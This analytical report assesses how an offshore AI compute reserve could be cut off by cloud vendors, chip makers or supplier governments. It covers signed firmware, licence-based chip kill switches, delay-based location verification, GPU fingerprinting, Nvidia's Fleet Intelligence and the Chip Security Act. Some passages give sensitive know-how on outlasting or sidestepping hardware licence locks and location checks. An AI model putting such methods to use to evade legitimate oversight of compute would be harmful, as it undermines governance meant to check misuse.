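Two earlier disputes involved ordinary office services. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

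Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during a process that ended with the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both versions can be true, because the court kept its service when the official lost his. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators closed the account. Later that year, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

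Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in western India, and the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later the company lost its Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that Microsoft had acted without notice and had blocked data and software Nayara had paid for. It argued that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff and that Microsoft was relying on its own interpretation of European sanctions. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the services and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

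Microsoft, an American company, had cut off Nayara, an Indian customer, because of European law. The list of governments that can give orders about a reserve should therefore include those of the cloud firm's important markets as well as its home government. Nayara got its accounts back in about eight days after going to a local court, which is somewhat reassuring. But the court did not have to overcome an order from Washington, which Microsoft might have found much harder to set aside.

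Anthropic's shutdown hit American customers, which gave the government a reason to end it quickly. Khan's case is worrying because, if a cloud firm can disconnect one sanctioned person and leave everyone around him connected, an entrencher can exclude the reserve's users with almost no harm at home.

### Cloud software that runs without its vendor

Semafor reports that the Fable 5 suspension "injected fresh urgency" into Europe's plans for technological independence. Cloud vendors were already selling products for that purpose. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and OpenAI offer. It finds that these products can increase domestic control over computing and data but often leave the customer dependent in a different way.

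Machines installed on the customer's premises can still depend on the vendor. AWS Outposts, for example, is a cabinet of Amazon hardware that Amazon manages from one of its cloud regions. If the connection to that region fails, virtual machines already running continue, but the customer cannot launch, stop or change any. Amazon warns in its documentation that the product isn't designed for disconnected use.

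The standard version of Microsoft's Azure Local can go longer without contact, but it must connect to Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it misses the deadline, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer cannot create new ones. A reserve on such a system could keep serving a model that was already loaded, while its owners gradually lost the ability to do anything else.

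Other products put the control plane on the site. Google says the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which has no outside connection, can stay disconnected permanently, and a customer or local partner can operate it instead of Google. Microsoft offers a disconnected version of Azure Local with local management and a local identity system. In both cases, staff bring in updates as files. These products remove the quickest way to shut down the site, since the vendor has no live connection through which to close an account. But their typical buyers are ministries, military units and factories, so a vendor proposing one for 12,500 servers should be able to show a disconnected site of similar size.

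Even a disconnected cloud relies on digital certificates that expire, which its parts use to recognize each other. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for managing software across many servers, the standard installer issues certificates that last a year. Local staff can renew them if they hold the signing key. Certificates from the public authorities that web browsers trust now last at most 200 days, and the limit for new ones falls to 100 days in March 2027. A reserve that depends on foreign authorities for these certificates could have trouble within months unless it can issue its own and get its users to accept them.

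Commercial software may also need an annual licence. Some programs merely put the customer in breach of contract when it lapses, while others stop. (Licences and attestation on the accelerators themselves are a separate problem.)

Security updates are harder to replace. An old version of a cloud system keeps working, but attackers learn more of its weaknesses every month. A military site can reduce the danger by staying off the internet, but an offshore reserve can't, because the exiled institutions and researchers it serves have to reach it from several countries. With local certificates and licences that don't lapse, the software could probably run existing work for a year or more, but the risk of a break-in would keep growing unless local engineers could write their own fixes.

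Vendors have tried to answer this objection by promising access to their source code. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would contest in court any order to suspend cloud services in Europe. It also promised to store copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. In January 2026 Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, which has its own control plane and identity system and is run by staff based in the EU. Amazon says this cloud could keep running without the rest of its network, and that authorized local staff would have a copy of the source code.

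These promises are useful, but a court case takes longer than five hours, and engineers who have never built Microsoft's cloud from its code would need time to learn how. Amazon still owns its European cloud, so the cloud's German managers could receive conflicting orders from Berlin and Seattle, much as Nexperia's managers in China did.

A host can avoid much of this by running open-source software from the start. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, has run its own large cloud on OpenStack, an open-source system, since 2013. Many supercomputing centers use an open-source program called Slurm to assign work to their machines. Nvidia bought the company that develops Slurm in December 2025, but the open-source licence lets existing users keep, copy and alter the version they have. A host that runs its own system needs a permanent staff of engineers who know it well, and the service is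 less convenient than what the large cloud firms provide.

### What to ask the operator

The European Commission's sovereignty levels for cloud services cover some of these matters, but they are worded for public tenders. Someone assessing an offshore reserve can ask about them more directly.

| Question for the operator | Answer that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Who could stop every job or delete the storage tonight? | Anyone who works for a company that the supplier government can command |
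| With the vendor's link cut, can users still sign in tomorrow? | "No" or "We have never tried" |
| Can you switch off every server and start it again while disconnected? | Any server needs a key or permission from outside |
| Who holds the master encryption keys and the backups? | The vendor has the only usable copy |
| What expires in the next two years, and who can renew it? | There is no list, or only the vendor can renew something essential |
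| Who may cut the vendor's link, and how quickly? | Someone who needs a meeting first |
| Who can repair a serious security flaw without the vendor? | Nobody on the local staff |
| Which models can you run from weights stored on site? | None, because users call a foreign company's service |

A bad answer to the first question is enough to fail the whole reserve, because the cut-off could come before any other precaution had time to work. An operator with no local security engineers would run into trouble more slowly and could still be useful for ninety days.

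The assessor should ask for a demonstration in which the vendor's credentials are cancelled, a few hundred servers are shut down completely, and the local staff restart them, add a new user and load a model from local storage. If the staff need to phone the vendor at any point, the reserve still depends on the vendor for that step. Unplugging the vendor's link while a job is running proves little, since running jobs usually survive that.

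## Check whether the chips could be switched off remotely

Even a local team that passes this demonstration depends on accelerators whose firmware only the maker can write, so the maker, or a government commanding it, might be able to stop the chips remotely. There are four possible ways to do this, each with different requirements.

| Route | What the outsider needs | In AI chips sold today? |
|---|---|---|
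| Stop command | A network path to the machine, and a password or built-in function that makes it obey | Servers obey their administrators; Nvidia denies that its chips obey anyone remotely |
| Harmful update | The maker's signing key, and someone or something that installs the update | Yes, the chips take firmware and driver updates |
| Withheld update | Only a refusal | Yes, but installed chips keep working |
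| Lapsed licence | A chip or firmware that checks for a licence, and control of the key that signs new ones | No public sign of it in Nvidia's accelerators, though some optional software works this way |

Each server in the reference reserve has a baseboard management controller, a small computer that can switch the server off or reload its firmware even when the main processors are not running. In the documentation for its H100 servers, Nvidia recommends putting this controller on an isolated network. In a self-run reserve, local staff hold the passwords, so an outsider would have to break in. In a vendor-managed reserve, the vendor may already have the passwords, and its employees could turn off all 12,500 servers within minutes. Local staff could turn the servers back on once they had taken over the controllers.

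A shutdown command sent to the accelerator itself would be harder to undo. Nvidia's public documentation describes no way for Nvidia to send one, but the idea is plausible, since the Dutch company ASML can reportedly disable its lithography machines remotely. An owner can reduce the risk by keeping the accelerators on an internal network and letting outside users reach only a few gateway servers.

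### Why only the maker can change the firmware

Before Nvidia releases firmware, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Circuits in the H100 check the signature when the chip starts and reject firmware without a valid one. This protects the owner from attackers loading their own code, but it also prevents the host's engineers from running replacement firmware.

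The check takes place inside the chip and needs no connection. An H100 that starts today with its installed firmware should therefore still start next year, even if Nvidia no longer provides support.

The host can do slightly more with drivers. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the core of the operating system, so local engineers can repair some faults there. But this driver loads a signed firmware file onto a control processor in the accelerator, and Nvidia releases that file without its source code. Much of CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs use to run calculations on the chips, is also closed-source.

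A signature proves who made an update but not that the update is harmless. If a government forced Nvidia to write firmware that disabled the reserve, the file would have a genuine signature, but someone would still have to install it. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says the company patches its products with the user's knowledge and consent. An owner who runs the reserve can decline the update, but if a vendor manages it, the same company may both send the update and install it.

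Refusing all updates from the day of the cut-off protects the host against anything written afterwards, but not against a fault planted in an earlier update and set to trigger on a later date. A supplier government that plans ahead would therefore have a better chance of shutting down the chips than one that acts in haste.

In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected a common kind of cryptocurrency mining and slowed it to about half speed. The chip, its firmware and the driver performed the check together. Nvidia then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. The card is evidence that a maker can limit one kind of work, but not that it can do so on chips sold without the restriction, because the RTX 3060 had it when customers bought the card.

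Withholding updates is easier but takes much longer to have an effect. Nvidia normally supports its long-term data-center drivers for three years, and an unsupported driver keeps running. The reserve would gradually become easier to hack, and some new models would need software that the old driver could not support. The owner could probably go on for years running models chosen before the cut-off if it had saved copies of every driver, firmware file and software library. It has to make those copies early, because the vendor can quickly close the download site.

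### Licence servers and attestation

Some Nvidia software does need a licence that is renewed regularly. Nvidia's virtual GPU product lets an operator divide one accelerator among several virtual machines. Each machine borrows a licence from a licence server, typically for a day, and renews it automatically. According to Nvidia's documentation, a machine without a licence starts at full capability but is restricted after 20 minutes and restricted further after 24 hours.

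Nvidia offers a licence server that it hosts and another that customers can run on their own premises without an internet connection. A reserve that assigns whole physical accelerators to its users needs neither, because the ordinary data-center driver works without one.

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it runs. Each H100 leaves the factory with its own private key and a certificate from Nvidia. When a customer asks for proof, the chip measures its firmware and signs the result. A verifier then compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values and checks whether Nvidia has revoked the certificate. For example, a hospital that wants to hide patient records from the data center's staff might require attestation before sending any data.

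Nvidia runs an online service that makes the comparison, and it publishes a tool that customers can use to do it themselves. The tool can use saved reference values, but it cannot check for new revocations while offline.

An H100 can still compute after failing a check. The work stops only if the operator has made something else depend on passing the check. For example, a server might release the key to a model's weights only after Nvidia's service has approved the chip. If that service disappears, the model keeps running until the next restart, and then its weights stay locked. Local staff can change this rule if they control that server.

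Nvidia could also deter outside customers by revoking the certificates of the reserve's chips. The chips would still work, but customers who rely on the certificates might refuse to send data to the chips.

| Function | With no connection to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Starting a chip with installed firmware | Continues |
| Running jobs on whole accelerators | Continues |
| Virtual GPUs using Nvidia's hosted licence server | Restricted after the current licence runs out, typically within a day |
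| Virtual GPUs using a local licence server | Continue until the purchased licences expire |
| Attestation through Nvidia's online service | Fails |
| Attestation with local tools and saved values | Continues, without news of revoked certificates |
| Installing saved drivers and firmware | Continues |
| Getting new security fixes | Fails |

This favourable situation could change if Nvidia made an outside connection a condition of sale. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports which chips a provider has and where they are. Its stated purpose is to combat smuggling. Reporting doesn't itself stop a chip, but an owner who has to keep Nvidia's software running and connected cannot isolate the site,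 and later versions of the software could do more than report.

### What Viasat and CrowdStrike reveal about recovery

The American company Viasat provides internet access through a satellite called KA-SAT. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the network that managed its customers' modems. They sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, which stopped the modems from connecting. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. The European Union, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia.

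In Germany, the turbine maker Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity because they did not need the satellite link to run. Viasat said the attack had not permanently damaged the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors in the following weeks to get customers back online.

The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and, at the time, automatically downloaded small files describing new threats. On 19 July 2024 the company released a file that its software could not read correctly, and computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed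 operations.

Many of the machines crashed each time they started, so they could not download the fix. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand. Encrypted disks also required a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the affected software was back online by 25 July.

Local staff could repair a similar fault in the reserve's server software. If each of the 12,500 servers took 15 minutes of hands-on work, the repair would take 3,125 hours, or about ten working days for 40 technicians. Faulty firmware inside the accelerators could be much worse, since repairing it might require tools or a newly signed file from the maker. CrowdStrike wanted its customers to recover, and Viasat paid for new modems, but an entrencher would want to prevent recovery.

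The owner's main protection is to turn off automatic updates and install each new version on a few machines first. Trying an update on 125 servers for a month would limit an immediate fault to 1% of the reserve. A delayed fault could pass the trial, so the owner might also keep some servers on an older version permanently and accept that they are less secure.

### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker accelerator it had designed for China to comply with American export rules. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks". A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a device.

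In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also claimed that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Heise's *Nvidia's response to China* points out that the regulator did not identify the experts. The regulator also gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function, and Nvidia could have developed the technology without building it into that chip.

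Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. Its security chief, David Reber, then argued in the blog post on kill switches that any built-in switch would give hackers a single point to attack. His example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. This is a reasonable argument against building a switch, but the post contains no test results that would show whether one exists.

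A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, as "skeptical" of the accusation because the announcement had so little detail. By contrast, Notebookcheck's *China linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips* reports that the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia.

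An outsider could not easily prove that an H20 has no remote shutoff. An owner can record the chip's network traffic, study the published part of the driver, and run the chip in isolation to see whether it stops. These tests can reveal a chip that regularly contacts its maker or needs frequent permission to run, but they cannot rule out a hidden function that waits for an unusual signal or a distant date. An inspector would need the firmware's source code and the chip's design to rule that out, and would have to confirm that the chips on sale matched them.

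Both sides also had interests beyond security. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s, while Beijing wanted Chinese firms to depend less on American suppliers. A government can change what its companies buy without proving its technical case. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

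A secret off switch in today's chips seems possible but unlikely. If anyone discovered it, Nvidia would lose the trust of customers everywhere, and a signal from outside would not reach the isolated clusters that many of them run. The reserve's owner could keep the servers used in the operator's restart demonstration disconnected for several months, occasionally cutting their power. If the servers keep working, that is good evidence that the chips don't need frequent licence renewals, but they could still depend on a licence that lasts for years.

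### Chips that would need a licence to run

Several works besides *Superintelligence Strategy* propose chips that need regular authorization, usually to deter theft and smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also presents this authorization as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt dangerous AI development. Intel has already sold server processors with extra functions that stay off until the owner loads a signed licence.

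*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware-based version. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, so nobody can use the same licence twice. It then adds the permitted cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. The licences can arrive on a storage device, so the scheme also works on chips that are disconnected from the internet.

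*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could continue at reduced capacity when its licence runs out, rather than stop completely. That would make a large difference to a reserve that mainly runs already trained models and could tolerate slower answers.

Licences enforced by firmware could reach the market relatively soon, but a single weak point in the firmware might let an attacker escape the lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each new accelerator. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its usage allowance.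 An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

The added circuits would take up little of the chip. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Design, testing and secure key management would be larger burdens. A faulty block could stop legitimate work, and losing every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate. Petrie expects that designing and manufacturing the hardware would take years, and that replacing older accelerators would take longer still.

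*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious proposal, written for ARIA, a British government research agency. It would put each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip. The main purpose is to let countries prove facts to each other, such as that nobody used more than an agreed amount of computing to train a model, without revealing their secrets.

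The second processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking the accelerator unless it received a firmware update every three months. Depending on the settings, either the chip's owner alone or a group of countries could change those rules, for example by shortening the interval between required updates. Shared control would make it harder for one party trying to entrench its power to act.

The authors are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure or to enforce only simpler rules. They want the whole design to be open source so that every party can inspect it. That would answer much of the complaint in the H20 dispute, because a buyer would at least know what the switch could do and who controlled it. It would not protect a buyer who had agreed to give sole control of the switch to someone who later tried to entrench their power.

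Nvidia's objection to a single point of failure applies more to some of these designs than to others. Petrie's design spreads the lock across each chip, which makes it harder to break, but someone still holds the signing keys. He suggests requiring that several independent parties use them together. For an offshore reserve, the most worrying possibility is that the lock works as designed but its lawful keyholder has become the one entrenching itself in power.

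### A reserve on 90-day licences

Suppose all 100,000 accelerators in the reserve need a new licence every 90 days, and the renewal dates are evenly spread. About 1,111 licences then expire each day. If the supplier government stops all renewals, 100,000 × (1 − *t*/90) chips are still running after *t* days. Half the reserve has stopped by day 45, and all of it by day 90. Over those 90 days, the reserve does half its normal work.

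Useful capacity could fall faster than the number of working chips, because the eight accelerators in a server often work together on one model. If each chip has its own independent renewal date, the chance that all eight are still running after *t* days is (1 − *t*/90)⁸. After ten days, 89% of the chips would work, but only 39% of the servers would have a full set. Giving all the chips in a server the same renewal date solves this problem.

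Frequent renewal would keep the chips running longer after a cut-off. If the authorizer let the owner top up every licence to 90 days once a week, each chip would have between 83 and 90 days left at the cut-off. Almost the whole reserve would run for 12 weeks and then stop within a few days. If all the licences instead ended on the same date, a hostile authorizer could refuse renewal the day before, and all the chips would stop together.

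The type of meter also matters, because a licence that counts clock cycles lasts longer when the chips run slower. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, a 90-day licence under Petrie's firmware design would contain about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ cycles. By running the chips at half that speed, the owner could spread the same amount of work over 180 days.

With Petrie's security blocks, however, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A blackout on the first day of the cut-off would stop every affected accelerator until it got a new licence, even if its last one had been renewed that morning. The reserve's batteries and generators would therefore protect the chips' remaining allowance as well as their current work.

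### Representative Foster's plan

No accelerator in the reference reserve is known to need such a licence. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed chips, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would provide only for locating chips, not disabling them.

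Foster had already told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted regulators to write rules that would stop chips from starting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The stated purpose of both proposals is to deal with smuggling. The plan might pose little danger to an offshore reserve if a lawful buyer's licence never had to be renewed. But if the supplier government could revoke the licence or let it lapse, it could shut down the reserve remotely.

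Congress has not considered the new plan. Even if it passed a law, regulators would still have to write the rules, and chip designers, who have strong commercial reasons to resist, would have to build the mechanism. A mechanism that required new circuits would affect only future accelerators, but a firmware update could also reach some installed ones.

An owner could refuse that firmware and keep the old version. But if Nvidia delivered the licence check and an urgent security fix in the same signed file, local engineers could not separate them. They would have to choose between a chip that an outsider could lawfully switch off and one with a weakness known to attackers.

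## Work out what location verification would reveal and permit

The Chip Security Act, which Foster already co-sponsors, would require companies to check where exported accelerators are. Checking their location is a much weaker power than switching them off, but it is closer to becoming law. An assessor has to work out what an entrencher could learn from the checks and what else it would need to shut any chips down.

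### How a delay becomes a distance

The leading method, delay-based verification, uses landmark servers, which are computers that a trusted party runs at known places. Suppose an owner says that an accelerator is in Norway, and a landmark server in Oslo tests the claim. The server sends the accelerator a random number over the internet and starts a clock. The accelerator signs the number with its private attestation key and sends the result back, and the server stops the clock when the reply arrives. A valid signature shows which chip replied. Since nobody could have predicted the number, the chip must have signed it after the clock started.

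Light travels through optical fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds can be at most this far away:

*d* = ½ × 200 × *t* = 100*t* km

If a server in Oslo gets a reply from a chip after 8 ms, the chip is within 800 km of Oslo. That circle includes Stockholm and Copenhagen but not Moscow, so the reply rules out Moscow without proving that the chip is in Norway. If a second server in Trondheim gets a reply after 3 ms, the chip must also be within 300 km of Trondheim. Each additional server can shrink the area where the circles overlap.

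The result is an upper limit because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond lost this way adds 100 km to the limit. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply shows little about where the chip is, since a 40 ms reply could come from 4,000 km away or from across town over a congested line. Some links are also faster than fiber, so a verifier who wants a limit that holds for any link has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which puts the limit for an 8 ms reply at 1,200 km.

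Location verification is cheap compared with the chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The server estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

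Researchers have already demonstrated a basic version of location verification on H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia's first version might therefore not cover the reference reserve's H100s, although the H100 demonstration suggests that a software update could add them later.

### Recognizing a chip without its key

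Timing a reply helps locate a chip only if that chip sent the reply. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) worry that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its private key. They propose recognizing each chip by small manufacturing differences, which would be harder to copy than a key.

The test makes the processing units inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the record of many races is the fingerprint. A random number, the seed, determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark server would send the chip one of those seeds, compare the reply with the record and measure how long the reply took.

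Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each. They used eight of the ten runs as the record and two as the test. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

Those are good results for 24 chips, but the reserve has 100,000. Even if the single-run accuracy held, one round of checks would misidentify about 1,200 of them, and accuracy would probably fall as more chips resembled each other. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of chips to require more recorded fingerprints. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

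Another problem is that the verifier has to subtract the running time, about 2.9 seconds per run, from the total delay. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the distance would be uncertain by 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognize that the timing has to be consistent, but their accuracy figures concern only identity. Because the method needs a record from before the sale, it would cover the reserve's installed chips only if the owner let someone record them now.

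*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a method for a customer who rents a GPU and wants to check the provider's claims. The customer runs a small program that measures how long each processing unit takes to read different parts of the memory. The program combines a summary of these timings with network measurements, then produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record so that nobody can alter part of it unnoticed. Another person can check this "topology certificate" without a GPU or help from Nvidia.

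The timings were very stable, with a typical variation of 0.09 clock cycles on an RTX 5090 over six hours at full load. The timings also reveal the type of chip. Nvidia's B200, for example, consists of two pieces of silicon, and reading memory across the join took 30 cycles longer. The method distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but these were different products, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could tell one H100 from another. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim.

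They located the B200 using RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices that volunteers host around the world. They discarded one of 169 devices because it reported a physically impossible time. Measurements from the rest placed the chip within 44 km of the data center where the provider said it was, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest device measured 0.79 ms, which means the chip was at most 79 km from it. An older V100 was further from any of the devices, and the method placed it only within 270 km of its declared site. A coarser measurement of another machine, supposedly in Sofia, could not rule out Reykjavik.

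Customers need no special permission to run these tests, so a reserve that accepts outside users should assume that any of them, including someone working for the entrencher, could find out roughly where the machines are. The provider can refuse to run the program or cut the power, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge, but it would struggle to ban timing programs while still letting customers run their own code.

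### Timing compared with inspections

Avellar and Grunewald compare ways to confirm that exported chips are still where they should be, considering only methods that could be in use within about a year.

| Check | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald rate it | What the owner has to allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Access to records | Works only against less sophisticated smugglers |
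| On-site inspection | High | Entry to the building | Takes many staff and costs a lot |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Cameras in the server rooms | Easier to falsify than a visit |
| Random return request | High | Removal of a chip | Embassies need storage and trained staff |
| Delay-based verification | High | A reply over the network | Shows nothing until someone installs the chip |

The last weakness matters a lot for smuggling, because chips can disappear from a warehouse before anyone plugs them in. Inspectors can open the boxes, but they can also be fooled. Prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose using timing as a continuous first check, followed by video or a visit when something looks wrong.

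For an offshore reserve, the order of preference is different. Timing checks reveal the least about the site, but they require a connection that the owner may want to cut. An inspection works on a disconnected site but lets foreign officials, or auditors who report to them, see how it operates. The proposed return request would worry an owner most. The owner of a randomly chosen chip would have 24–48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, which would check the serial number and return it. This is the only check that gives the supplier government possession of hardware, and an entrencher might keep it.

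### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence as optional software for its customers. A program on each server reports power use, workload, temperature and errors to a central service, so that an operator with several data centers can find overheating or failing chips. Nvidia says the software can read this information but cannot change how a GPU runs.

The tool also has a location function. Avellar and Grunewald describe Nvidia's location technology as based on delays to servers that Nvidia runs, so it works on the same principle as the Oslo example.

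Nvidia has required some foreign AI cloud providers to use the tool since 30 November 2026. CBS News reports that the results will support Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about as many as the reference reserve but a small fraction of what Nvidia has sold. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia has not disclosed what will happen to a provider that refuses.

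The requirement is most likely to affect a rented reserve, since its operator may be the kind of provider Nvidia means. It might not cover a ministry that runs its own accelerators, although Nvidia could write similar terms into any sales contract.

The reports on chip health could be more useful to an entrencher than the location. A 150 MW site is visible from space, but satellite images don't show how many accelerators are working. If Nvidia had a year of reports on workload and errors, an entrencher who obtained them would know how many chips still worked, how fast they were failing and whether the site was training a model or mostly idle. It could then act when the reserve was short of working chips.

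### Huang's testimony on 3 December

In 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Los Angeles Times article *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he blamed "sources of leakages" in a vast supply chain. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips.

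Jensen Huang's prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. But he also told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling", as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports, and called for industry and government to share information.

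The most useful part of the testimony concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang saying that computers often stay in their boxes at a data center for weeks or months. Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to see every box. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia will not sell to. The Los Angeles Times dates this to the summer of 2025.

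Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. An incomplete inspection was enough for Nvidia to end sales, without proof of smuggling or even a wrong location. Nvidia could also end sales to an owner who refused inspectors for a good reason, such as protecting exiled users. But a no-sale list only blocks future purchases, so Nvidia could not use it to stop the accelerators Megaspeed already had.

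### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga lead a group of House sponsors. The bill would make the Secretary of Commerce require location verification for exported advanced chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. The original deadline was 180 days after enactment.

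Reporting a chip's position over a network is only one way to comply with the bill. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes two other routes for sites without an outside connection. One is an audit or inventory at the approved destination. The other is certification by a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips. A self-run reserve could use only the audit or inventory, because giving an American company control of the chips would defeat the purpose of owning them. A chip company would also have to tell the government if it obtained credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with its chips.

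The Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a rule that disables a chip outside a permitted area). Commerce therefore can't use the bill to demand a kill switch. As worded, the clause doesn't stop Nvidia from building one voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one in another law, as Foster's licensing plan might.

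The bill has advanced far but has not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reports that in July senators were preparing to add it to the annual defense bill through a package of amendments. By November it was in the Senate's version of the defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, wanted to keep it in the final text, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December, members of both parties were still pressing for action before the end of the year.

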